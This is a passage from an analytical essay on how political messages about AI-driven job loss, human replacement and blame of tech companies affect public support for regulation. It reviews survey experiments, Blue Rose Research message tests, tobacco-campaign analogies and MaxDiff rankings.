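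Everyone then answered a yes-or-no question about whether politicians should intervene on automation and AI. In the control group, 64% said yes. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced statement by 4.0, while the optimistic statement lowered it by 2.6. The pessimistic statement also made people 12 points more likely to mention job losses when they gave their reasons. Battiston and colleagues found no significant differences by political ideology. The extra mentions of job losses came mostly from people who had been optimistic beforehand, so there was no sign of a backlash in the group most likely to resist the message.

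"Intervene" can mean almost anything, though, and when people chose from a list of nine policies, the pessimistic statement's effect differed much less from those of the other statements. The policies closest to AI regulation were stronger rules for AI and social media and the breakup of big technology companies, which Battiston and colleagues grouped together. In the United States, support for this group rose by 3.0 points after the pessimistic statement, 2.5 after the optimistic one and 5.6 after the balanced one. Those differences are small enough to be chance. But if an optimistic statement works about as well as a pessimistic one, the gain probably comes from hearing a politician talk about AI at all. The pessimistic statement did win more support than the optimistic one for a tax on robots.

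Battiston and colleagues also asked whether people would sign one of three Change.org petitions, which matched the three statements. In the control group, 45% were willing. The optimistic statement lowered willingness to sign any petition by 3.0 percentage points and the balanced one lowered it by 3.5, but the pessimistic statement made no significant difference. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, therefore applies only to the optimistic and balanced statements, which a campaigner for regulation is least likely to use. The paper mentions the Luddites, who smashed textile machines, but its experiment didn't measure unrest. Only about 3% of the sample actually signed a petition, and the researchers couldn't link those signatures to the statements.

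People over 65 were an exception, as they were 7.7 points more willing to sign the pessimistic petition after the pessimistic statement. Battiston and colleagues checked many subgroups, which makes a chance finding more likely, but this effect is about four times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), so chance is an unlikely explanation.

None of the statements made people think their own jobs were at greater risk. Respondents seem to have wanted intervention for the sake of workers in general. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a seven-country study, is consistent with this. It found that support for regulating AI did not differ by occupation, although people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive. A slogan like "They want to replace you" may therefore persuade even listeners who don't expect to be replaced themselves.

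Unlike the recent experiments on extinction warnings, this one surveyed participants again. About two months later, 2,991 of them responded, and the groups no longer differed in whether they wanted politicians to intervene or in which policies they preferred. If the groups were of equal size, the follow-up had roughly a three in four chance of detecting the original 6.7-point gain had it fully persisted, and would probably have missed a gain half that size. The effect of reading a job-loss message once evidently fades, though perhaps not completely. The American election and the fall of the German government, which took place between the two surveys, may also have affected the results.

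### Forecasts that did not change policy views

The political scientist Baobao Zhang had reached a different conclusion in "No Rage Against the Machines: Threat of Automation Does Not Change Policy Preferences", which circulated in 2019 and appeared in conference proceedings in 2022. Zhang ran three experiments that told people about the jobs automation could eliminate. People who saw evidence that automation was the bigger threat to jobs kept their opposition to trade and immigration, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). They also became no more supportive of policies to prepare workers for future disruption, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *No Rage Against Machines* (2019).

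Zhang and Anil Menon later tried a more alarming forecast. In March 2024, they surveyed 2,440 Americans and told some of them that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) reports that the three forecasts, taken together, made people more concerned about technological unemployment, but an imminent date made little difference to their alarm. Support for a universal basic income, job retraining and limits on automation did not change.

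These results conflict with those of Battiston and colleagues less than the titles suggest, because the researchers asked about different things. Zhang's first experiments dealt with trade, immigration and retraining, so they couldn't show whether people wanted stricter rules for AI. The two sets of results are fairly close on retraining. Battiston and colleagues found that all three of their statements raised support for education and training by similar amounts, so the gain didn't depend on a warning about jobs. The results conflict mainly on the general question of whether politicians should intervene at all.

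Part of that disagreement may arise because Zhang gave people information, while the fictitious politician described a problem and then promised to fix it. People who have just read a promise to protect workers have a remedy in mind when they are asked whether politicians should act. In the previous section's formula, the promise may have raised r, the share of the risk that a policy seems able to remove, while a forecast alone raises only p. We can't tell from this experiment how well the pessimistic half of the speech would have done by itself.

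Given its sample size, Menon and Zhang's comparison of all three forecasts with the control group would have had an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 6.5 points if the four groups were equal in size and the policy questions had been yes-or-no. The study could easily have missed a gain of three or four points. Its result is good evidence against a large effect on support for limiting automation, but weak evidence against a modest one.

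An average can also hide opposite effects on different people. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2022) gave people in the United States and Germany scientific information about automation's likely effects on work. The information reduced their concerns, but it changed the policies they wanted in opposite directions depending on their prior beliefs. The same forecast may alarm a complacent person and reassure someone who had expected worse, as the expert-opinion argument seems to have done in the AI Impacts polls.

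Information about workers' own occupations has sometimes changed their policy preferences where a general forecast did not. Golin and Rauh, in *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, told American workers the probability of job loss in their occupation, which changed their preferred levels of taxes and government handouts. Battiston and colleagues cite an unpublished experiment by Massimo Anelli and co-authors in which workers watched videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for restrictions, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

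That last distinction is encouraging for campaigners who want rules rather than benefits. In *Technological Risk and Policy Preferences*, Gallego, Kuo and colleagues (2021) also found that people who were worried about technology supported slowing innovation, but found little evidence that they wanted more compensation for workers. Menon and Zhang's result on limiting automation conflicts with this. Together, the studies suggest that a job-loss message can increase support for restrictions when it shows people a machine doing their own work, but that a forecast that gives a date usually can't.

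The message could also discourage people from engaging politically. Granulo, Raff and Fuchs (2026), in *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement*, analyzed survey data on 37,079 people in 38 European countries. People who thought AI would replace labor rather than create it were less satisfied with democracy and less politically engaged with technology. In an experiment with 400 Americans, those who read that AI replaces labor reported a greater loss of trust in democratic institutions and less willingness to engage politically with future developments in AI than those who read that it creates labor.

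The experiment compared two messages about jobs without a control group, so some of the difference could come from good news encouraging people rather than bad news discouraging them. Battiston and colleagues did have a control group, and found that their pessimistic statement did not reduce willingness to sign. But the politician in that statement promised to act, which may have kept pessimism from turning into resignation. In LMU Munich's *Perception of AI influences attitudes toward democracy*, Granulo suggests telling people that democratic choices can still shape AI's future. A message about replacement could make the same point, unless it makes the people it accuses sound unstoppable.

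### Numbers that make a forecast less alarming

*Framing Effects of AI Unemployment Information* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments, with 1,907 people in China, on how to present statistics about job loss. In the first, everyone read a made-up forecast that AI would replace 58% of human jobs by 2033. One group read only that. A second group also read a list of the industries that would lose jobs, such as logistics, manufacturing and sales. A third group read the same list with percentages beside the industries that added up to 58%.

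People who saw the percentages felt less threatened by AI and thought mass unemployment less likely. The plain list made no significant difference compared with the forecast alone. In the six later experiments, which compared only the two lists, the version with percentages lowered perceived threat by 0.4 to 0.6 points on a seven-point scale, even when the total was slightly higher, at 59% rather than 58%.

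Wu and colleagues attribute this to how people combine evidence. People treat each industry in a list as another reason to believe the forecast, and they add these reasons up. When each industry comes with a number like 8%, they average the numbers instead, and the result seems small.

A simpler explanation may be that some readers found the forecast confused and believed it less. In English translation, one version says that 28% of the replaced positions will come from the service industry and 30% from all other industries. These shares should add up to 100%, but they total only 58%. If the Chinese original has the same flaw, this explanation would fit the fifth experiment, where the percentages reduced perceived threat only among people with a high tolerance for ambiguity. Wu and colleagues describe such people as processing uncertain information in more detail.

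The sixth experiment included a policy question, but it was about support for AI research rather than regulation. Average support was 5.25 among people who saw the percentages and 4.68 among those who saw the plain list. Perceived threat accounted for only about 0.13 of that 0.57-point difference. None of the seven experiments had a group that read nothing about unemployment, so they can't show whether the forecast itself reduced support for AI research. A campaigner who breaks a big number into small ones may make it less frightening, and adding a list of industries doesn't necessarily make it more frightening.

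### Losing a job to a machine or to a person

The experiments so far treat replacement as a prediction about jobs. In *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019) studied how people react to imagining it. People tended to prefer that other workers be replaced by humans rather than robots, but when they thought about losing their own jobs, they preferred to be replaced by a robot.

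The reason is that the two kinds of loss affect a person's self-image differently. Someone who loses a job to another person may feel inferior to them. People compare themselves less with a robot, so being replaced by one threatens their self-image less. It does seem to threaten their economic future more, since skills that a machine has made worthless may be worthless to every other employer too. According to Big Think, Granulo's team also surveyed 296 manufacturing workers. A third of them expected technology to replace them soon, and they still preferred robots to people as their replacements.

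This counts against the idea that machines insult human dignity just by taking over human work. When an individual worker is replaced, losing the job to a machine seems to hurt their pride less than losing it to a colleague. In a 2019 press release from the Technical University of Munich, Christoph Fuchs suggested that employee representatives might react less strongly to automation than to outsourcing. Battiston and colleagues cite experimental work by Sophie Borwein and co-authors that supports this for voters. Political messages about protecting workers were less effective when they referred to automation and AI than when they referred to immigration or offshoring.

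People find it hard to blame a machine, and those who lose out to one often blame other people instead. *Misattributed blame* argues that opposition to globalization has economic origins, but that the people it hurts often blame the wrong cause and then demand policies that do little to help them. Zhang's experiments suggest that facts alone won't redirect the blame.

A replacement message gives people someone to blame, which might provoke some of the anger that automation otherwise doesn't. Granulo and colleagues didn't test this, because the human replacement in their experiments was a rival for the same job, not the head of a technology company. The videos discussed in the next section, which combine job loss with blame for corporations, come closer to testing the idea.

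### Machines that outdo people

A machine may hurt people's pride more when it is both better than they are and like them. In *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016) showed 311 Americans a four-minute documentary-style video. Half saw an interview with an android modeled on its engineer, with hair, skin and clothes. The other half saw an identical interview with a humanoid robot that was clearly a machine. Within each half, some viewers learned that the new robots could lift weights, play tennis and chess, and solve problems, while others learned that the robots could do these things better than humans.

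Yogeeswaran and colleagues then measured how much people saw robots as a threat to jobs, resources and safety, which they called a "realistic" threat. They also measured how much robots seemed to threaten human identity by undermining human uniqueness, or "the very essence of what it means to be human". Finally, they asked whether people supported a government robotics program and the use of tax money for robotics research.

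| What viewers saw | Realistic threat (1–7) | Identity threat (1–7) | Support for robotics research (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android that outperforms humans | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| Android, no comparison with humans | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| Humanoid that outperforms humans | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
| Humanoid, no comparison with humans | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

Only the android that outperformed humans stood out. It made people feel that robots in general threatened their livelihoods and identity, and it reduced support for research. Telling people that the more mechanical robot could outperform them had no significant effect on any measure. A bare claim that machines will surpass humans may therefore have little effect, and it's hard to say how the result applies to AI systems that have no body but write and speak much as people do.

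It would be tempting to conclude that the threat to human identity is what turned people against the research. The published correlations suggest otherwise. Support for research had a correlation of −0.45 with realistic threat and −0.30 with identity threat, and the two threats had a correlation of 0.65 with each other. The standard formula for a partial correlation estimates how identity threat relates to support among people who feel the same level of realistic threat:

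(−0.30 − (−0.45 × 0.65)) ÷ √[(1 − 0.45²)(1 − 0.65²)] ≈ −0.01

That is practically zero. The same calculation for realistic threat, among people who feel the same level of identity threat, gives about −0.35. So people who felt that robots threatened human uniqueness were less keen to fund them, but apparently only because they also worried about jobs and safety. Yogeeswaran and colleagues didn't report this calculation. It relies on rounded figures from one sample in 2016, and it describes how attitudes correlate without showing what causes them. Another limit is that their question was about funding. Someone who feels that a machine diminishes humanity might want it banned but be indifferent to a research budget.

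Later studies also found this feeling, but their results differ on its effects. Mays (2024), in *Authentic impediments*, found that beliefs about whether robots threaten human identity were among the strongest predictors of fear of robots. In a dissertation, Grundke had 104 people work with a robot and 589 others work with a simulated AI. The results confirmed that people feel their status is threatened when a machine does job-relevant tasks better than humans can. Contrary to Grundke's expectations, the people who felt this most were more willing to interact with the machine, perhaps because they also noticed that it was useful.

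### Humanity as one group

A threat to everybody could also bring people together. In *Could A Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?*, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) proposed that robot workers make racial and religious differences seem smaller by drawing attention to what all humans have in common. They called this sense of shared human identity "panhumanism". Six studies with 3,312 participants in total supported the hypothesis.

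The effect seems to depend on how people picture automation. IFOW, a research institute that studies the future of work, reports in its summary of the studies that the countries automating fastest had high levels of prejudice. Jackson and colleagues argue that this is because automation often reaches workers as a gradual shortage of jobs with no obvious cause, which leaves them competing with one another. In their account, workers who picture robots replacing humans have something concrete to unite against. The Association for Psychological Science's *Automation Fuels Anti-Immigration Fears. Time to Rethink How We Talk About It?* describes how competition for jobs strains relations between native-born workers and immigrants.

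Jackson and colleagues studied prejudice, and feeling closer to other humans doesn't commit anybody to a view on AI regulation. Panhumanism could still suit a campaign that needs support from both parties, because a message about machines taking humanity's place is concrete in the way they suggest and puts every voter on the same side. But unlike robots on a factory floor, the replacement message is also an accusation against particular people, those who want to replace everyone else, so it divides humanity again. Listeners might see a very large "us" and a very small "them", or they might sort the accused by party.

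### Threats to livelihood and to human standing

These experiments involve two kinds of threat. A threat to livelihood is the prospect of losing work, pay or security. A threat to human standing is the prospect that people will no longer be special, needed or in charge. If the government replaced every lost wage in full, the threat to livelihood would mostly disappear, but some people might still hate the thought of a world where no human effort matters.

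A job-loss message already covers the threat to people's livelihood, so a replacement message that only repeats "AI will take your job" adds nothing but an accusation. It could also add a threat to people's standing. The successionist version of the message is almost entirely about that threat. Richard Sutton's view that nothing is sacred about human DNA doesn't threaten anyone's wages, and a retraining program wouldn't address it.

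The two fears also suggest different policies. Compensation, such as a basic income funded by a tax on AI, could satisfy people who worry only about their livelihood. People who worry about their standing have more reason to want limits on what companies may build, so the replacement message should work better in a campaign for restrictions. The evidence that it does is thin, because Yogeeswaran and colleagues raised both threats at once and the threat to identity had almost no separate relationship with support for research.

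An experiment could test whether telling people they won't be needed adds support for a ban beyond the prospect of job loss. Two groups would read that AI may take most jobs and that the government will make up the lost income. One group would also read a sentence saying that people would no longer be needed for anything important, and the other would read a sentence of the same length about the economy. Both groups would then say whether they support a ban on AI systems that outperform humans at most tasks. If the sentence about not being needed didn't raise support, a campaigner would have little reason to expect more from quoting a technologist who looks forward to that future.

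## Tests of messages that blame companies and the wealthy

Campaigners who warn about lost jobs usually blame someone, most often technology companies and billionaires. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that tests messages for Democrats, has data on whether assigning blame helps. Its main result looks encouraging for the replacement message, but the firm measured support for a party, not for regulating AI.

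### The video experiments

Blue Rose Research shows people a video during a survey and measures how much it raises their support for Democrats. In its March 2026 deck on AI and affordability, the firm pooled experiments run between January 2025 and March 2026 on more than 1,000 social-media and influencer-style videos, and compared the results by topic. Videos in a category it calls "AI-specific populism" raised support for Democrats more than videos on other topics did.

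The deck prints one script as an example. It opens by forecasting that AI will eliminate 75% of jobs within five years, and says mega-corporations would choose to fire everyone, keep the profits and leave the viewer with nothing. It then proposes an "American Stability Plan". Anyone who loses a job to AI would get a new one, with income protected up to $250,000. The plan would also guarantee health care with no premiums, and housing for anyone willing to work. Corporations and billionaires who profit from AI would pay for it all. The script ends by accusing opponents of lying about whether the country can afford the plan, and tells viewers, "They work for the bots. We work for you."

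A viewer who warmed to the Democrats after watching this video might have been afraid of unemployment, angry at corporations, or pleased at the thought of free health care. The video combines all three appeals, so the test can't separate their effects. Blue Rose's heading credits much of the effect to "solutions" in "bold, populist terms", not to blaming corporations alone. To measure the effect of the blame, the firm would have to show another group the same video without the lines about mega-corporations and bots.

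The word "they" also changes meaning. At the start, it refers to mega-corporations that want to save money on wages. By the last line, it seems to refer to rival politicians, because the speaker is contrasting whom each side works for. That line comes close to a replacement message, since it suggests that those politicians work for machines instead of voters. But it doesn't allege that anyone wants AI to replace humanity.

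The script also proposes no regulation of AI. Companies could automate as much as they liked, provided they paid for the consequences. The plan offers people compensation for the threat to their livelihood but does nothing about the threat to their standing.

Support for a party and support for regulation could even move in opposite directions. If Democrats campaign against "the bots", some Republicans may decide that regulating AI is a Democratic cause. The video would then win votes for Democrats while making it harder to pass a bill that needs both parties. If an experiment measured only party support, the video would look like a success.

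The comparison between topics is also weak because nobody randomly assigned the videos' topics, even if Blue Rose randomly assigned who saw each video. The AI videos may have had better writers or benefited from a fresh subject. Some top performers may also have scored well by luck. If 1,000 videos all worked equally well and Blue Rose measured each one's effect with a standard error of one point, chance alone would put the top scorer about 3.2 points above the average. Averaging many videos on a topic reduces this problem, but a campaigner who copies a single high-scoring script should expect it to do worse the second time.

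Survey respondents also watch whatever message the survey shows them. Weekend Reading's *Bringing a Survey to a Gun Fight* argues that such trials can't show which message would get people's attention amid everything else in politics. The trials might underestimate the effect of accusations, because people may share a message that makes them angry, and they can't do that within a survey.

### Messages for candidates for governor

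*Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026), a separate deck that Blue Rose Research prepared with the climate coalition America Is All In, tested individual messages for governors' races. The ones that attack Big Tech did rather badly. The gains below are in percentage points of support, presumably for the Democratic candidate, and the percentiles presumably compare each message with others the firm has tested.

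| Message | Gain | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| People, not machines, should make important decisions | 1.9 | 95th |
| Protect people from AI scams and deepfakes | 1.7 | 92nd |
| Machines shouldn't steal or replace human creativity | 1.3 | 69th |
| Put children's safety first | 1.3 | 68th |
| Stand up to Trump and Big Tech billionaires over data centers | 0.6 | 30th |
| Stand up to Big Tech over data centers' local costs | 0.6 | 28th |
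| Use AI to prepare for extreme weather | 0.4 | 20th |

Blue Rose concludes that messages about guardrails and human decision-making work better than "more abstract concepts like fairness and corruption". This is only weak evidence against leading with a villain, because the messages also differ in topic. Both attacks on Big Tech are about data centers and utility bills, while the winning message is about health care, job applications and legal rights. The winning message also has a villain, since it promises to stop corporations from hiding behind algorithms.

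The differences are also small, with the best message beating the attacks on Big Tech by 1.3 points. With support near 50%, reliably detecting a gap that size would take about 23,000 people per message, based on the sample-size formula given earlier. Blue Rose could use far fewer by adjusting for how people had voted in the past, but the deck gives no margins of error for these messages, so the ranking could easily change if the test were repeated.

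The messages about decisions and creativity share the claim that machines shouldn't take over something that belongs to people, and neither includes the claim that anyone planned it from the start. If their advantage is real, a campaigner using the replacement message may get most of the benefit from naming what people stand to lose, without having to prove what technologists secretly want.

Inclusive Abundance, a Blue Rose client, gives a more favorable account of naming villains. Its *Democrats Don’t Have to Choose Between Populism and Abundance* (2026) reports that Blue Rose has found across its work that the most effective messages name one. But in the survey Inclusive Abundance commissioned, of 3,007 people in 50 competitive congressional districts, respondents were most likely to blame rising costs on politicians who would rather fight than fix problems. Billionaires (59%) and big corporations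 (58%) were about ten points lower. This result suits Inclusive Abundance, which wants government to build more and cut red tape, and a question about the cost of living may not carry over to AI. Still, campaigners can't assume that voters will blame a company when they could blame politicians instead.

### Why distrust may not help

In a Blue Rose Research poll of 2,716 Americans on March 10, 2026, most respondents distrusted two statements about AI by leaders in government and the technology industry. The statement that AI will create economic productivity that benefits everyone drew distrust from 56% and trust from 36%. On the statement that AI will not cause widespread job losses, 67% distrusted it and 26% trusted it.

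The leaders are the same in both questions, so the 21-point gap between the answers must come from the statements. People were judging how likely the claim was as well as who was making it. The questions also group government and industry leaders, so someone who distrusts only politicians would give the same answer as someone who distrusts only executives.

People who already think that companies will sacrifice workers for profit will probably believe a message that accuses companies of doing so, but it may not persuade them because it tells them nothing new. In Blue Rose Research's other deck, 69% of people agreed that decisions about AI should not be left to a small group of private technology companies, and 17% disagreed. An accusation that makes the same point would have limited room to increase agreement.

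Distrust of companies also seems to be a poor predictor of support for regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, found no significant association between trust in technology firms and agreement that AI requires regulation, but it did find that support rose with perceived risk. If these associations are causal, a message that lowers trust without raising perceived risk will do little to build support. They may not be causal, and a question about a specific restriction, such as a ban, could produce a different result from a general question about whether AI needs rules.

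The study also asked people to choose between hypothetical regulatory schemes. They generally preferred government authority to self-regulation by firms, but they had no clear preference between the two when the AI was used in the workplace. This is a problem for campaigners who use the employment version of the replacement message, because they most need people to conclude that companies can't supervise themselves in the workplace.

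It also matters which companies the message accuses. The Future of Life Institute's campaign page names Google and Amazon among the companies building AI to replace people, but most Americans like both. In December 2025, Blue Rose found that 78% had a favorable opinion of Google and 76% of Amazon. Opinion of OpenAI was slightly negative, with 29% favorable and 36% unfavorable, and 79% hadn't heard enough about Anthropic to give an opinion. Fewer people like OpenAI or Anthropic, but a message accusing them might first have to explain who they are.

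However, suspicion of AI companies crosses party lines more than general economic populism does. Blue Rose found that 88% of people who voted for Kamala Harris thought America was rigged for the elite, compared with 41% of Trump voters. The two groups were only four points apart, at 72% and 68%, on whether decisions about AI should be left to a few companies. Campaigners who want support from both parties would therefore do better to accuse AI companies of something specific than to describe them as part of a rigged economy. Naming the executives may divide voters by party again, as it did in the dial sessions reported in Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026).

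### The criticism from ITIF

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank that objected to the 75% forecast, criticizes the whole deck as party messaging presented as research. ITIF says Blue Rose offered respondents false choices, used loaded language and gave too little prominence to its most balanced finding.

ITIF describes itself as independent and nonpartisan, but some of its donors would presumably pay the tax that the script proposes. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA among those who gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, alongside many companies in other industries and several foundations. These donations are a reason to check ITIF's arguments, which vary in quality.

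The complaint about party messaging is correct and applies to these experiments, because Blue Rose chose support for Democrats as its outcome. That doesn't make the measurement wrong, since a party can run a sound randomized test of its own advertisements and has good reason to want an accurate answer. But a firm working for one party has less reason to publish results that don't help that party, and no particular reason to ask about AI regulation.

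The complaint about false choices is also fair, given the bundled question described earlier, but it concerns the polling. A slanted question can't create a difference between people who saw a video and people who didn't, as long as both groups answer the same questions. The 75% forecast could create one, because it is part of the video.

ITIF's charge of loaded language is weaker. It objects that Blue Rose first describes the economy as rigged and then treats the 64% who agree as confirmation. But that description is commentary on Blue Rose's slides, which respondents had no reason to see. The survey question also let them answer that things are mostly fair for people who work hard, and they answered it in December 2025, before the surveys on AI.

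ITIF also says Blue Rose played down the finding that Americans are almost evenly split on AI's future, with 44% optimistic and 41% pessimistic. That finding is on the same slide as the figure ITIF considers too prominent, the 69% who expect AI more intelligent than humans to be mostly harmful. ITIF doesn't mention that the slide also shows only 18% optimistic about AI's long-term effect on society and 39% pessimistic. Optimism evidently depends a good deal on how the question is worded, so neither side should rely heavily on one wording.

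### Accusing the tobacco industry

Health campaigners have much more experience of accusing an industry. The best-known example is the "truth" campaign, which the American Legacy Foundation launched in 2000. It used television advertisements to tell teenagers how cigarette companies marketed their products and obscured the health effects of smoking.

*Evidence of a dose-response relationship between "truth" antismoking ads and youth smoking* (Farrelly, Davis and colleagues, 2005) uses a survey of about 50,000 students each year to compare trends in smoking with the amount of "truth" advertising. Smoking fell from 25.3% to 18.0% between 1999 and 2002. The paper attributes about 22% of that decline, or 1.6 percentage points, to the campaign, which is a large effect for advertising.

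But nobody assigned the advertising at random in that study. In *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009) describe an experiment in which researchers randomly chose which of a set of matched communities would get extra "truth" advertising. Afterward, attitudes and smoking did not differ significantly between communities with and without the extra advertising. With only seven communities and modest differences in how many students noticed the campaign, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

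Davis and colleagues therefore compared students who remembered seeing the campaign often with students who rarely saw it. Among students who didn't smoke at the start, those who remembered seeing it often had 25% lower odds of having taken up smoking. But students who dislike smoking may simply remember anti-smoking advertisements better. One of the four researchers also worked for the foundation that ran the campaign.

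Their figures also raise doubts about whether the accusation was what worked. Among students at high risk of smoking, those with high recall had 1.3 times the odds of believing that cigarette companies try to get young people to start, and 2.6 times the odds of believing that smoking a pack or more a day is harmful. "Truth" often made both points at once. Gottlieb (2005), in *US campaign contributes to 7% fall in smoking among teenagers*, describes an advertisement in which young people placed 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters. The advertisement both accuses the company and shows how many people smoking kills.

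Randomized experiments that tested these themes separately found little evidence that accusing the industry is effective. In *Antismoking advertisements for youths*, Pechmann and Reibling (2006) randomly assigned 1,725 California ninth-graders to watch one of nine videotapes of a television show, each with different advertisements. Advertisements attacking the industry did not significantly reduce students' intention to smoke. Advertisements showing young people with serious diseases from tobacco did, except among students with conduct disorder. The disease advertisements also increased hostility toward the industry, so showing a victim may be a better way to make people angry at a company than describing its motives.

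Sutfin's *Adolescents' Responses to Anti-Tobacco Advertising* found something similar with 488 teenagers. Advertisements about the industry's manipulation did no better than unrelated ones, and smokers who saw them tended to want a cigarette more. That may reflect a backlash among the people the message implicitly criticizes. People who use a chatbot every day might likewise hear an attack on its makers as an attack on their own habits.

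### An accusation tested on policy support

These tobacco studies measured smoking or the intention to smoke, not support for a law. An Australian experiment on alcohol and sugary drinks is more useful because it measured support for policies, and its design is much like the three-group test set out at the start. *Competing with big business* (Scully, Brennan and colleagues, 2017) randomly assigned 6,000 adults to hear different versions of a mock radio segment about a sports sponsorship ban or a tax. The control group heard only a short introduction to the health problem. A second group also heard a health advocate argue for the policy. A third group heard those arguments plus an attack on the industry, in which the advocate described its practices and motives, said it couldn't be trusted, and rebutted its likely objections.

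Adding the attack to the arguments did not increase support for the policy. On a seven-point scale, support was 0.11 points higher than in the control group with the arguments alone and 0.09 points higher with the attack added. Neither gain was statistically significant. People who got the attack had a slightly worse opinion of the companies than people who got the arguments alone, so they had taken it in.

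The attack had no statistically significant effect, and the published margins of error make it unlikely that it raised support by more than about 0.12 points, or 2% of the scale. The only version that significantly raised support at this stage, by 0.19 points, included a mother's story about trying to protect her daughter.

About two weeks later, 3,285 of the participants heard an industry spokesperson argue against the policy. Average support fell from 4.87 to 3.79, a drop several times larger than any gain from the advocates' messages. Support was then 0.31 points higher than in the control group among people who had heard the attack, and 0.26 points higher among those who had heard only the standard arguments. The difference between these two groups was not significant, even though the attack had warned listeners that the industry would try to change their minds. Everyone heard the spokesperson,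 so the experiment can't show how much of the fall the spokesperson caused, but a campaigner who accuses AI companies should plan for an industry reply.

Companies can also improve their reputation without answering the accusation. *Industry sponsored anti-smoking ads and adolescent reactance* (Henriksen, Dauphinee and colleagues, 2006) showed 832 students anti-smoking ads from either tobacco companies or the American Legacy Foundation, or ads about drunk driving. Intention to smoke was the same in all three groups, but the tobacco companies' ads made students think better of the companies. An AI company that advertises its concern for safety might get the same benefit.

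### How far the comparison reaches

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. A teenager who is angry at a cigarette company can refuse its cigarettes, but someone angry at an AI company can't refuse to be replaced. That could make a law more attractive to them or make the situation seem hopeless. By 2000, smoking had been killing people for generations, and the campaign could represent those deaths with body bags on the pavement, whereas the replacement of humanity is a prediction. Most people also find AI more useful than tobacco.

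The messages also allege different motives. Campaigners against tobacco and drinks companies accused them of wanting money, which hardly anyone doubts. Scully's participants already rated the companies about 5.5 out of 7 on average on questions such as whether they only cared about making a lot of money. A successionist message alleges something most people have never considered, that someone would be content for humanity to give way to AI. It therefore has more room to change what people believe about the accused, but also a greater risk that they won't believe it.

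## Polls and ranking surveys that compare reasons for concern

Campaigners rarely run an experiment on every message they consider, so they use cheaper surveys to decide which worry to talk about. The results of these surveys seem to conflict, and they depend heavily on what people are asked to compare. Extinction came last when Americans had to pick the most compelling message about AI, but they rated it as highly as any other risk when they could rate each one separately.

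### Eighteen messages in order

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* tested messages on 1,063 Americans on October 20 and 21, 2025. The study was a joint project of the campaign agency Blue State, the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three for each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. No theme was about people who intend AI to take humanity's place, though a message about jobs overlaps with that idea.

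The test used MaxDiff. Each person saw 15 screens of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling on each screen. There were 18 messages in total, so each person saw each one about 3.3 times on average. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in the whole survey.

If someone picks A as the most compelling of the four messages on a screen and D as the least, then A ranks above the other three, and B and C rank above D. Only the order of B and C remains unknown, so each screen settles five of the six possible comparisons. Over 15 screens, that makes 75 comparisons per person, or nearly 80,000 in total. The 18 messages form 153 pairs, so the survey has about 520 comparisons for each pair, which is enough to put the messages in a fairly reliable order.

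Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, behind those about jobs and children. People more often chose messages on the other three themes as the least compelling. Existential risk ranked last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it came fourth out of six among 18- to 24-year-olds.

The order of the themes is less reliable than the order of the messages, because each theme consists of just three one-sentence messages. A different writer might have written better messages about extinction or worse ones about jobs. One mental health message, about an AI therapist that left the speaker doubting what was real, did so badly that it lowered the whole theme's score, while the other two averaged about zero.

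A bigger limitation is that the survey had no control group, so it can't show whether a message raises or lowers support for regulation. A message's score is roughly how often people pick it as most compelling minus how often they pick it as least compelling. People make one pick of each kind on every screen, so the 18 scores must average zero, however persuasive the messages are. Suppose the jobs messages raised support by 6 points and the extinction messages raised it by 4. People might rank them in the same order if the jobs messages had raised support by 1 point and the extinction messages had lowered it by 1. A campaigner would want to use both kinds of message in the first case but only the jobs messages in the second.

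There is some evidence that a MaxDiff ranking can at least predict which messages persuade people more. Priorities USA's *MaxDiff for Message & Policy Testing* (2022) compares such rankings with randomized trials. Priorities USA, a group that helps Democrats win elections, worked with the polling firm Data for Progress on messages for President Biden's Build Back Better plan. In a randomized trial, they tested the top, middle and bottom messages from a ranking of ten. The message about jobs raised support by 5%, the one about health care by 2%, and the one about competing with China not at all, which is the same order as in the ranking.

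They then did the same with climate policies. Net support (support minus opposition) was 31 in the control group, 46 among people who read about the top-ranked policy, 30 among those who read about the middle one and 24 among those who read about the lowest. The order again matched the ranking. Three items would fall in the right order by chance one time in six, and in both tests one time in 36. This is decent evidence for the method, although Priorities USA was promoting the method to other campaigns.

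But the two trials also show that a ranking doesn't measure whether each item raises or lowers support, which requires a control group. The lowest-ranked item had no effect in one trial and apparently lowered net support by 7 points in the other. The middle item helped slightly in one trial and had no effect in the other. If the same held for AI, extinction's last place could mean that messages about it helped a little, did nothing or did harm.

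A ranking also depends on which items are in it. Environmental harm did best in Social Change Lab's British trial but wasn't among Seismic's six themes. Replacement might have come first or last if somebody had included it. Some subjects may do well in almost any list. In *Fossil fuels are harming our brains*, Kotcher, Maibach and Choi had 1,644 Americans rank ten statements about air pollution by how concerning they found them. The top three all mentioned damage to children's brains. Children may be a good theme for AI campaigners mainly because people care about children.

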